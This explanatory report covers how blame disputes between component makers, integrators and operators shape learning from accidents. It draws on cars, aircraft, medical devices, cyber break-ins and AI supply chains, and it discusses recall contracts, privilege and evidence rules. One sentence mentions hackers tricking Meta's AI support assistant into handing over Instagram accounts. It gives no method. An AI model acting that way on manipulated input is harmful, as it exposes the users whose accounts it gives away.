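# Blame disputes between component makers and integrators after accidents, and their effect on safety learning, from cars, aircraft and medical software to AI models

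## Who are the parties, and what does learning from an accident involve?

A blame dispute is a disagreement after an accident over whose part, design or conduct caused the harm, and who should pay for it. Such disputes arise when several companies contributed to one product, such as a car with another firm's airbags or a chatbot that runs on another firm's AI model. Safety learning means noticing a failure, explaining it, telling others at risk, fixing it and checking the fix. Blame disputes and safety learning draw on the same engineers, test results and internal documents, so a dispute can affect whether the same failure hurts someone else.

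### Component makers, integrators and operators

A component maker supplies a part, physical or software, for another company's product. An integrator combines parts from other companies and sells the result as its own. An operator is the organisation that uses the finished product. For an Airbus airliner, one component maker is the specialist supplier of the Pitot tubes, small probes on the outside of the aircraft that measure its airspeed. Airbus is the integrator, and the airline that flies the aircraft is the operator.

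AI products have the same three positions. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes one company that develops a voice recognition model, a second that builds it into a tool for checking lung X-rays for signs of cancer, and a British NHS hospital that uses the tool on patients. The voice company is the component maker and the diagnostics company is the integrator. When the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots, its maker is called a model provider. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Other sources use these terms differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the integrator the "deployer". Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a system is the company behind the whole system, not the maker of a model inside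 it.

One firm can hold two roles. In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had put its own driving software into a modified Volvo and ran the car on public roads itself, so it was both integrator and operator. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta as both the assistant's provider and its deployer. Roles can also shift after a sale. A deployer that fine-tunes a model, training it further for its own purposes, also becomes a developer of the system, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency.

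### Cause, fault, payment and prevention

People arguing about an accident tend to treat four separate questions as one: what caused the harm, who was at fault, who must pay, and who can best prevent a repeat.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out the usual test of cause in *Designing Responsibility* (2017): an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test nearly every accident has several causes, and singling one out takes a further judgement, often about what somebody ought to have done. Fault also depends on whether the people involved knew, or should have known, what might happen, and whether they could have acted otherwise. Thompson rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. He has officials and managers in mind,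 but a supplier makes much the same argument when it says any competitor would have sold the same part.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm a defect causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to the makers of defective components and software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and by focusing narrowly on who must compensate, they overlook other useful parts of responsibility. Among these, the duty to prevent a repeat matters a great deal here.

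An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A battery company changes the chemistry of its cells. The new cells run hotter during fast charging, though still within the agreed specification, and the company tells its customers this. A scooter company fits the new cells without repeating its charging tests. A rental firm charges the scooters overnight on a fast charger from a fourth company, and one scooter catches fire and burns a worker.

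The change of cells was one cause of the fire, because the old cells would not have burned. The fast charger was another. The scooter company bears most of the fault because it knew of the change and ran no tests. The rental firm pays because its contract contains an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses from specified claims. The charger company can do the most to prevent a repeat, since one software update lowering the charging current would protect every brand of scooter that uses its charger. A court could correctly decide who was at fault and who pays without the charger company ever hearing about the fire.

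The case is also an interaction failure, meaning it arises from a combination of parts that each work acceptably in other combinations. The new cells work with a slow charger, and the fast charger works with the old cells.

### Five steps of safety learning

Safety learning has five steps, and companies can stall at any of them.

- Detect: somebody notices that something went wrong. This includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a scooter battery that a night worker finds too hot to touch.
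- Explain: investigators work out why. A root cause analysis is an investigation meant to find the underlying causes of a failure, not only its last trigger.
- Disclose: whoever has the explanation tells the others at risk, including companies that use the same part in different products.
- Fix: a company with access to the fault changes the part, the product or the way people use it.
- Check and spread: somebody confirms that the fix works, and the lesson reaches products and companies that had no accident.

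This is a working division, and others have divided the subject differently. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort responses to harm in AI supply chains into stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing it. Compensation has no counterpart among the five steps because a settlement can pay every victim without completing the explanation of the accident.

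Their hypothetical case shows how the steps can fall to different companies. A firm updates a voice-to-text model that hospitals use for doctors' notes. The update improves the model overall but makes it worse at recognising a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. A second firm's model reads those notes to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its estimates become less accurate. Several hospitals notice a problem and drop the sepsis firm, but only the voice firm can fix the update, and it may not know that the sepsis firm exists. A hospital that switches to another sepsis model may gain nothing, because the new one could read the same faulty notes. Because of chains like this, Brown argues, organisations that spot a problem need a way to report it to the supplier best placed to fix it.

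Companies have so far disclosed few AI incidents in their filings to the US securities regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, under 2%. These filings exist to inform investors, and many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to a large company's shareholders. The figure is therefore little guide to what companies told customers or suppliers in private, but an outside firm with the same problem could learn very little from the filings.

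This report assesses each case in cars, aircraft, medical software and AI by what happened at each of the five steps: who noticed, who explained, who told whom, what changed, and whether anyone checked.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Technological accidents seldom result from a single error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so responsibility for them is hard to assign. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of several barriers to accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists the others as bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and software ownership without liability.

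Thompson does not think the problem is hopeless. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) uses the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 workers. Nobody could sensibly hold one person responsible for all the environmental damage that followed, but a narrower question, such as who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well, is easier to answer. The national commission on the spill traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Thompson would then assign named people to watch for structural faults in future, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to do so.

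Thompson writes mostly about people inside organisations. The problem is probably worse between companies, because no common manager can order everyone to hand over their records. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer in an AI chain knows the model's limits but not how people will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know the limits. They give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the user: companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and only appear in use. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of each firm's view the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes as firms' limited sight of the chain beyond their own contractual partners.

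Hopkins and colleagues expect this to produce a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the integrator blames the model provider's update, the model provider blames the integrator for building the model in badly, and poor records make it hard to show that either is wrong. They base this on the structure of the industry, and only real disputes can show whether companies actually behave this way.

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

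One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the autopilot lost its airspeed readings, and control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and the crew never recovered. French investigators cited the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems to the crew, training, and the pilots' responses. American news outlets led with the pilots' actions. Airbus had already recognised an icing problem with the tubes on this model and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

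After the Uber crash, too, early suspicion fell on the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Volvo's own safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

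Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after months of inquiry had already put the fault on the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' reports of pain. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident. Elish's evidence is a handful of chosen accidents and their mostly American press coverage, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

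### Narrow repairs and changed assumptions

Misplaced blame matters for learning because it can end the inquiry early. If the pilot is the explanation, the remedy is to retrain pilots.

Even a correct explanation can lead to a narrow repair that removes the immediate fault but not the assumptions that allowed it. Replacing the Pitot tubes after Flight 447 would have been a narrow repair. The assumption behind the accident was that pilots who spend most of a flight monitoring a computer can take over at once when it disengages, and Elish cites decades of research suggesting that people do this badly. Google's self-driving car programme did change this kind of assumption. It moved away from designs in which a human takes over in the hardest moments, after its engineers decided that they could not reasonably solve the handover problem. The US government did something similar after Deepwater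 Horizon when it split up the agency that had been responsible for both promoting offshore drilling and policing its safety.

In the scooter case, replacing the cells is a narrow repair, and the deeper change is to stop assuming that a part within its specification needs no new tests. Such assumptions are often about what another company will do, so they are hard for one company to correct alone and awkward to admit during a dispute.

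### Does blame hide knowledge or produce it?

There are two opposing views of how blame affects learning from accidents. The first is that blame makes companies hide what they know. A firm that may have to pay if its part is defective has reason to say little and to keep its test results from the other firms. The voice-to-text company in the case from Hopkins and colleagues has this incentive, and they expect it to resist responses that would cost it money or expose proprietary information. If this view is right, people learn more when investigators leave blame aside.

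The other expectation is that blame makes companies investigate harder, because a firm that may have to pay wants to find the fault before an opponent does. Thompson adds a reason to think that an inquiry without blame can teach less. The commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson argues that its report therefore used phrases like "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so nobody could tell which jobs to redesign. Thompson wants to know who did what to guide the redesign, and treats punishment as a separate matter.

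Blame could help learning at one step and hinder it at another. The threat of a lawsuit might push a company to investigate a fire thoroughly and then to keep the findings secret. A case would be evidence of hiding if a company knew of a fault and kept it from others at risk while it argued over the cause, and evidence that blame helps if a company found or fixed a fault only because somebody was pressing a claim.

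## Why does it pay each company to contest the cause and keep its findings private?

Keeping quiet about the cause of an accident can be the cheapest option for one company, even when it is costly for everyone together. An invented example shows how.

### What a finding costs the firm that holds it

Suppose a component maker and an integrator face a $100 million bill after an accident. Nobody has established the cause, and each firm expects to pay half. Then the component maker's engineers find an old test result that points to their part. Disclosing it would raise the component maker's share from $50 million to $80 million. It would also let the two firms correct the products already in use, which would prevent $40 million of later losses, half of them the component maker's.

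Disclosure would cost the component maker $30 million and save it $20 million, so it stays silent. If the firms had agreed in advance to each pay half regardless of the cause, the component maker would disclose. The table gives the component maker's costs in millions of dollars.

| Who pays the bill | What the component maker does | Its share of the bill | Its later losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
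| The firm at fault pays more | Stays silent | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| The firm at fault pays more | Discloses | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Each firm pays half | Stays silent | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Each firm pays half | Discloses | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When each firm's share of the bill depends on fault, the component maker saves $10 million by keeping its result private, but the two firms together lose $40 million. The integrator would gain $50 million from learning the result: $30 million off its bill and $20 million in avoided losses. It could in principle pay the component maker to disclose the result, but it cannot value a result it has not seen, and an offer to sell one would reveal that the component maker had evidence against itself.

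Silence is also risky, because the integrator's lawyers might find the result anyway, perhaps too late to prevent the later losses. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected cost of silence reaches $80 million and the component maker gains nothing by it. With a penalty for concealment, silence would stop being worthwhile at a lower chance of discovery. But if people hurt later cannot trace their injuries to the part, the component maker bears fewer of the later losses and has more to gain from silence.

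The same sums explain why firms contest the cause even when they have nothing to hide. Each percentage point of blame costs a firm $1 million, so a study that shifts five points to the other firm saves the one that commissioned it $5 million, even if the study prevents no future accidents.

An equal split of the loss removes both temptations, but it also gives each firm less reason to prevent accidents, because each bears only half of the loss that its own carelessness causes. Suppose a test would cost the component maker $6 million and avert an expected loss of $10 million. The test is worth running, but the component maker would save only $5 million, so it skips the test.

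### A recall contract that keeps both firms careful

Chao, Iravani and Savaskan (2009), in *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts*, looked for a contract that would solve this second problem. In their model, a manufacturer (the integrator) buys one component from a supplier and makes the rest of the product itself. If either firm's component fails because of a design fault, the manufacturer must recall every unit. (An earlier version of the model appears in Chao (2007), *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains*.)

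The notation is as follows:

- λₘ and λₛ are the initial failure rates of the manufacturer's and the supplier's components.
- eₘ and eₛ are the firms' efforts to improve them, each between 0 and 1. Effort cuts a failure rate from λ to λ(1 − e), and it costs more and more as it approaches 1.
- Λ = λₘ(1 − eₘ) + λₛ(1 − eₛ) is the failure rate of the whole product.
- ω is the cost of a recall per unit sold, and c is the cost per unit of a root cause analysis.

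The contract covers a single period, which is the product's useful life. The chance of a recall during that time is 1 − exp(−Λ). Neither firm can observe the other's effort, so the contract cannot simply require it.

The benchmark is the effort that a single owner of both firms would choose. That owner would keep improving the supplier's component until the marginal cost of the supplier's effort equalled the marginal saving in recalls, ωλₛexp(−Λ). The same condition holds for the manufacturer.

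Under Contract S (selective root cause analysis), the firms set a date and investigate only failures that occur before it. For those failures, the firm at fault pays the whole cost, including the analysis. For later failures, the supplier pays a fixed share of the recall cost. Under Contract P (partial cost allocation), the firms investigate every failure and always split the cost, with the supplier paying a larger share when its own component failed than when the manufacturer's did.

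With T at zero, Contract S becomes a fixed split, and both firms make too little effort, for the reason in the example above. With T at the end of the product's life, the firm at fault always pays everything, and both firms make too much effort because part of the reward comes from passing the cost to the other firm. Suppose the supplier's component would fail in the third month and the manufacturer's in the ninth. If the supplier prevents the first failure, it avoids the entire bill, but the recall still happens six months later at the manufacturer's expense.

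The best threshold therefore lies in between. When analysis is free, Chao shows that the right fixed share R is the supplier's portion of the combined failure rate, and that the right threshold is

T = −ln(1 − Λexp(−Λ)) / Λ,

with Λ taken at the benchmark effort. For a product with Λ = 0.5, which has a 39% chance of a recall, the firms should investigate failures in the first 72% of its life. For Λ = 0.1, a chance of about 10%, the figure is 95%.

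The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own effort. More effort by one firm makes effort more worthwhile for the other, because a good component is worth more in a product that will not fail for some other reason. Several equilibria can therefore exist, and the analysis concentrates on the one with the most effort because both firms prefer it.

The main result of Chao and colleagues is that either contract can bring both firms to the benchmark effort, but Contract S yields higher profits because the firms pay for fewer investigations. They also compared the contracts numerically over 17,280 combinations of costs and failure rates, choosing the terms each time to maximise the manufacturer's profit. Total costs under Contract S averaged 0.39% above those of a single owner, against 0.76% for a fixed split and 37.1% for Contract P, which led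 to excessive effort. In the worst cases, costs were 6% above the single owner's under Contract S and nearly 16% above under the fixed split.

On these figures, firms would usually lose little by agreeing to split the bill in fixed shares, regardless of fault. That matters because the component maker in the invented example also discloses its findings under a fixed split. However, the figures come from assumed cost functions, not real recalls.

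The model also leaves out the value of an explanation in preventing the next failure, which matters most for safety learning. Its firms investigate only to divide the bill. Contract S does better partly because nobody investigates late failures. Skipping those investigations saves money in the model but could be a serious loss in practice.

A dispute over money can lead companies to find out why a product failed, as in a case that Chao and colleagues use to justify the cost of analysis. When Lenovo recalled 205,000 laptop battery packs made by Sanyo, it sent each customer a replacement before either company knew why the batteries overheated. A detailed root cause analysis followed only when Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the $17 million cost.

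### When the analysis is wrong, slanted or has no single answer

Chao and colleagues' model assumes that the analysis "perfectly identifies the component that caused the quality problem" and that both firms accept its result. The effect of an imperfect analysis has to be inferred, but the model's arithmetic gives part of the answer.

Suppose an honest analysis names the wrong firm one time in five. On average, the supplier then pays 80% of the cost when its own component failed and 20% when the manufacturer's did. These are the terms of a Contract P, though the firms didn't choose them. A small error rate might help by curbing excessive effort. As the error rate approaches one half, the split approaches equal and both firms again take too little care, and they have also paid for the investigation.

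A slanted analysis is worse. If the firm at fault pays everything, a firm that gets the finding changed can save the whole bill, so it may spend money on that instead of on a better component. It can hire experts who test only the other firm's part, and it can withhold its own records, like the component maker with the old test result. The contract that best rewards care before an accident therefore also gives firms the strongest reason to hide evidence afterward. It would work well only with an investigator who can see both firms' records and whom neither firm can influence.

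The model also assumes that exactly one component is at fault in every recall. This doesn't hold for an interaction failure like the scooter fire, where an analysis that must name one component can't be correct. Chao notes that Baiman and colleagues had earlier distinguished product designs in which a failure can be traced to one part from designs in which it can't. With the second kind, companies have to use fixed shares.

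### How the law divides the bill

When companies have not agreed how to divide payment, the law's default rules mostly tie it to cause or fault. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full award from any one of the responsible companies. That company can then bring a claim for contribution to recover the others' shares. Many US states have limited joint liability so that some or all defendants pay only their own percentage of the award, which means the percentages determine what those defendants owe the injured person from the start.

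The component maker and the integrator would both like to show the injured person that the product was sound, but each would also like to show that the other's part was at fault. US courts often let defendants with a common legal interest exchange confidential documents without losing legal protection for them. But a company that expects to blame its partner later has little reason to share its best analysis.

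An indemnity can settle in advance who pays. If a supplier promises to cover every claim, whatever its cause, the integrator can disclose its own mistakes without paying more, although it also has less reason to avoid them. Many indemnities cover only claims that arise from a defect in the supplier's part, so the companies still have a reason to dispute the cause. AI suppliers' terms contain similar promises and exceptions.

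An indemnity also covers only as much as the company that gives it can pay. In 2003 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 vehicles in the United States to replace ignition coils from the supplier Bremi. The recall cost $83 million, according to Chao, when Bremi's annual revenue was an estimated $40 million. A supplier that could owe more than its annual revenue has to consider whether admitting fault would bankrupt it.

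The US component parts doctrine affects how closely companies work together. Under the version that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself was defective. The seller is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A company that only sells a sound part is usually not liable.

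This protects a maker of screws or switches from answering for every machine that contains them, which seems reasonable. But the doctrine can also discourage component makers from joining in the design work that would catch an interaction failure. In the scooter case, the battery company would run little legal risk by selling cells to an agreed specification. If its engineers had helped design the charging system, they might well have noticed that the new cells ran too hot on a fast charger, but the company could then have shared liability for the combination.

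### Privilege, protective orders and settlements

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through discovery, which makes a hidden test result more likely to come out. In the invented example, a company gains nothing by staying silent if that chance is high enough. Legal privilege makes disclosure less likely.

Two legal protections matter most for keeping findings private. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that attorney-client privilege can cover communications between a company's lawyers and the outside experts who help them give legal advice. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers or their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company can therefore have its lawyers hire the investigators and then argue that the report is confidential.

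Neither protection hides the underlying events. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Keys to Success in Cyber Incident Response in 2026* (2026) that "facts generally are not privileged," though the rules may differ considerably between the United States, the EU and the UK. Temperature readings from a burnt battery would not become secret because an engineer sent them to a lawyer, but the engineer's account of why the battery overheated might. Privilege therefore mostly protects the explanation, which is usually what other companies need.

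Privilege also discourages sharing, because a company can lose it by showing a privileged document to an outsider. An integrator that sends its supplier a full account of an accident may find that it must give the same account to everyone who sues. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence does leave room for private talks, because it bars parties from using offers and statements made in settlement negotiations to prove that a disputed claim is valid. Two firms can therefore speak fairly freely while they bargain, but no one else learns what they say.

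When a company does hand over documents in a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order that restricts who may see them and for what purpose. Some orders let the opposing side's lawyers and hired experts read a document but not its own engineers, usually to protect trade secrets. The engineers best able to fix the product then can't read any explanation of the accident that the document contains.

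A settlement can end a dispute permanently without making the findings public. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) describes court sealing orders and private "contracts of silence" that can keep everything secret, from the first exchange of documents to the sum paid. Lawyers described these practices as routine in product liability cases. A contract signed before anything goes wrong can also require silence, as some software makers' contracts with hospitals did.

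Both sides of a settlement can profit from secrecy. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) models a defendant whose product has hurt several people. An early victim's case would alert later victims and give them some evidence about the defendant's guilt, so the early victim can charge the defendant extra for keeping quiet. This bargain hurts the later victims, who have no say in it.

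The 2005 model is about how secrecy affects the product itself. A firm adopts a technology without knowing how safe it is, sells the product, and receives complaints from people the product injures. Each victim knows only about their own injury, while the firm sees all the complaints and can work out the true risk. It must then decide whether to keep or replace the technology.

If settlements are open, customers learn the risk too and will pay less for a dangerous product. The firm then bears the full cost of the harm, and it replaces the technology whenever the chance of safe use falls below

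μ − t / (NL),

where μ is the average safety of a new technology, t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers and L is the combined loss to the firm and the customer from each injury. With a million customers, a loss of $10,000 per injury and a replacement cost of $100 million, the firm would tolerate a technology one percentage point less safe than average and no worse.

Confidential settlements hide the risk from customers and prevent victims from pooling their evidence. Fewer victims can then prove their claims, so the firm pays for less of the harm. Daughety and Reinganum find that products are less safe on average under confidentiality than under openness, and that average safety can fall over time. They also find that customers who suspect products are less safe may buy less, so a firm would sometimes choose openness if it could prove cheaply that it was hiding nothing.

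One plausible assumption of the model is that secrecy weakens victims' cases. The model also has only one firm and no suppliers. Secrecy could do more damage when several companies are involved, because a confidential settlement between an integrator and a component maker silences the two organisations that know most about the failure.

Defenders of confidentiality argue that some cases would not settle without it, that companies have trade secrets to protect, and that publicity can attract weak copycat claims. *Illuminating Secrecy*, a legal analysis of confidential settlements, calls most of the debate "surprisingly shallow" about how secrecy changes the incentives to settle. By 2005, about a fifth of US states had been considering limits on confidential settlements for some time, mostly in cases involving serious dangers to public health and safety. All the federal judges in South Carolina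 had agreed to stop granting such secrecy, including in product liability cases.

### Repairs as evidence of fault

A company that changes its product after an accident seems to admit that the old version was bad. If juries could draw that conclusion, companies might delay repairs until the lawsuits were over. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence tries to prevent this. It bars the use of measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely as evidence of negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. Congress enacted the rule in 1975, and a 1997 amendment extended it expressly to product defects.

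The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also improve things after pure accidents. The committee quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee considered more important, was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

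The protection has several gaps, and some of them open up precisely when companies are blaming each other.

- **Control.** A court may admit a repair as evidence of who controlled something, if the parties dispute it. In a 1964 case against a road contractor, the judges allowed evidence that the contractor had put up warning signs after an accident, because this showed that it controlled that stretch of road. A component maker that insists the faulty function belonged to the integrator takes a similar risk if it then fixes the function itself.
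- **Feasibility.** A court may also admit a repair to show that a safer design was possible. In a 1961 case over a plane crash, Boeing's later change to an alternator shaft came in on this ground. A company can close off both exceptions by conceding the point, but the concession may help its opponent.
- **Timing.** The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. Suppose a company redesigns a part after one accident, and a second person is then hurt by an old part still in use. The second person can use the redesign as evidence. A company with thousands of old units in circulation may hesitate for that reason, although leaving the fault in new units would create more victims.
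- **Other companies' repairs.** Federal appeals courts have mostly refused to apply the rule to repairs by a company that is not a defendant. In Diehl v. Blaw-Knox, in 2004, a worker injured by a road-building machine sued its manufacturer, and the court held that the rule did not keep out changes that his employer had made to the machine afterwards. An operator's repair can thus count against the manufacturer.

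Courts also disagree about which later safety measures to exclude from evidence. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2022) compares two medical cases. In the first, a woman who lost most of a toe after using a cooling device wanted to show that the manufacturer had later added a warning against continuous use. A federal appeals court excluded the evidence and said the company's motive for the change was irrelevant. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, a trial judge in Ohio instead required a causal link between the injury and the later measure before excluding it. McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach because otherwise almost any later improvement becomes unusable as evidence. The disagreement makes it harder for a company considering an improvement to rely on its being excluded.

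The rule protects measures better than explanations. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that an incident report may recommend steps the company never takes, and the rule may not cover those because it concerns measures taken. If engineers list ten possible improvements and the company adopts three, an opponent may be able to use the other seven against it in court. Congress has gone further for aviation, with a statute that bars official crash reports from damages suits.

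Warnings can have even less legal protection than repairs. Texas has a similar rule, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* in the Texas Rules of Evidence, but an extra clause makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible against the manufacturer as proof of the defect. A manufacturer in Texas therefore has some protection if it quietly corrects its design, but creates evidence against itself if it writes to its customers about the fault. The clause gives manufacturers a direct reason to telephone instead of writing, although failing to warn customers at all carries other legal risks.

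### How lawyers and insurers shape an investigation

The best direct evidence on how these pressures work in practice comes from computer break-ins. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people in two stages: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from insurance and 5 others. In the first stage, they mapped the business of cyber insurance and presented twelve conclusions at a public online workshop where practitioners could contradict them. Participants rejected one. In the second stage, the researchers asked what lawyers advise during an investigation and why.

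A US company with cyber insurance typically reports a break-in to its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually answers. The law firm recommends technical investigators from the insurer's approved list, often at a discount of around 30%. The lawyers often hire the investigators themselves, mainly to support a later claim of privilege. The habits of a few lawyers can affect many investigations, because four law firms held 38% of the listings with insurers, and the largest worked with 80% of the insurers in the sample.

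Most of the lawyers discouraged formal written reports. One said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a court ruled on a forensic report about a data breach at Capital One, a US bank, and that at least 75% had not produced one since. An investigator estimated that under 5% of cases produced a formal report. Some lawyers edited drafts line by line, and one investigator described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable". Most lawyers preferred to give recommendations aloud or on slides, because a written list of missing precautions could help somebody sue.

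These habits make attacks harder to explain, disclose and check. Without a written account, investigators struggle to reconstruct an attack months later. Technical staff said a report helps a security department get money for repairs and track whether they are done. Most of the lawyers thought spoken advice was just as likely to be followed, although a sizeable minority disagreed.

Outsiders learn still less. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. These reports could help insurers learn which precautions work and price their policies accordingly, but Schwarcz and colleagues, who draw on the same interviews, found that insurers mostly go without them because they also pay if the customer loses a lawsuit. An insurer is in much the same position as the component maker in the invented example, because disclosure can hurt it in the present case,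 while the benefit comes later and goes partly to others. This frustrated some underwriters, and a few insurers had begun to demand reports.

Companies connected to the victim get similar treatment. When a break-in at one firm may affect its customers, they often ask what happened, and some have a contractual right to know. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers commonly respond with brief spoken updates limited to the facts known so far. A customer could use these updates to protect itself from a known intrusion, but would have trouble learning why the intrusion succeeded.

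Woods and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. Participants were describing their own work and had reasons not to blame their own profession. The researchers recorded opinions about the effects on security and did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more break-ins afterwards. Some participants saw no harm, and others valued lawyers and investigators who had worked together many times, particularly for small companies with no plan of their own. Nearly all the evidence is American. The findings apply to product accidents only by analogy, because a company that suffers a break-in, unlike a carmaker with a faulty part, is also a victim of crime.

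Still, the study is good evidence that fear of a lawsuit changes what investigators write down as well as who gets to read it. That fear may be out of proportion to the risk. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits reach the stage where a court can demand documents. They suggest that some law firms may stress the danger partly because it keeps them in charge. The practice has continued. In 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *Cyber Incident Response* to consider hiring investigators through their lawyers to help preserve privilege.

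After a break-in involving payment cards, however, the card industry's rules require the company to have a certified firm investigate and to share the results with the industry's standards council. After its 2013 break-in, the retailer Target accepted that people suing it could obtain the results of this investigation. It ran a second investigation under its lawyers, which a court agreed was privileged. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had copied this arrangement, mainly because they thought two investigations were too expensive and weren't needed to protect privilege.

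## What happened when carmakers and their suppliers blamed each other?

Car accidents reveal more about these incentives than computer break-ins do, because they involve real component makers and integrators, and because regulators and courts have forced the companies to make many of their internal records public.

### Ford, Firestone and the claims data

In the 1990s Firestone supplied most of the tyres for the Ford Explorer, a bestselling sport utility vehicle (SUV). Some of the tyres came apart at speed, and the vehicles often rolled over. *Don't TREAD on Me* (McDonald, 2001) cites 271 deaths and more than 700 injuries by October 2001, as counted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

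NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) describes how the tyres failed. A radial tyre has two steel belts under the tread, and rubber sticks poorly to the cut ends of the steel cords. Cracks can start there and spread between the belts. If the cracks grow large enough, the tread and the upper belt tear away from the rest of the tyre. The failures usually took several years of driving to develop, and they happened soonest in the hottest states.

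Firestone had the best evidence of the problem. By about February 2000 it had recorded 2,288 claims for property damage, 193 for injuries and 66 lawsuits over the tyres, according to McDonald. NHTSA had received only 46 reports in nine years, on about 47 million tyres, and did not think they justified an investigation. In 1998 the insurer State Farm told the agency about 21 claims, and a year later it telephoned to warn of more, but NHTSA still did not act.

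Ford had few tyre records because tyres were the only part of the vehicle with a separate warranty. Worried by tyre failures in the Middle East, it asked Firestone in March 1999 how the tyres were performing in the United States. Firestone replied with figures for tyres returned under warranty and called the return rate "extremely low". That September the companies began collecting tyres from dealers in four south-western cities. Firestone inspected all 243 by eye but cut open only seven. Six of the seven had begun to separate inside, one with a 19-millimetre crack. Firestone still told Ford in April 2000 that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies", and Ford was about to close its inquiry when NHTSA opened one in May.

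A Houston television station, KHOU, prompted NHTSA's investigation by reporting in February 2000 on fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. Complaints to the agency then rose from a few dozen to more than 300 by early August. NHTSA asked Firestone for its claims data and received it in July. Ford got the data two or three weeks later, analysed it, and found that the failures were concentrated in one tyre size and in tyres from the factory in Decatur, Illinois. On 9 August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use.

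The companies then disagreed about who had kept the data from whom. Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, said in testimony published by the trade news site Just Auto that Ford had "virtually pried the claims data from Firestone's hands". John Lampe of Firestone told a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2000 (*Senate Hearing 106-1141*) that, to the best of his knowledge, Ford had never asked for claims data before that summer.

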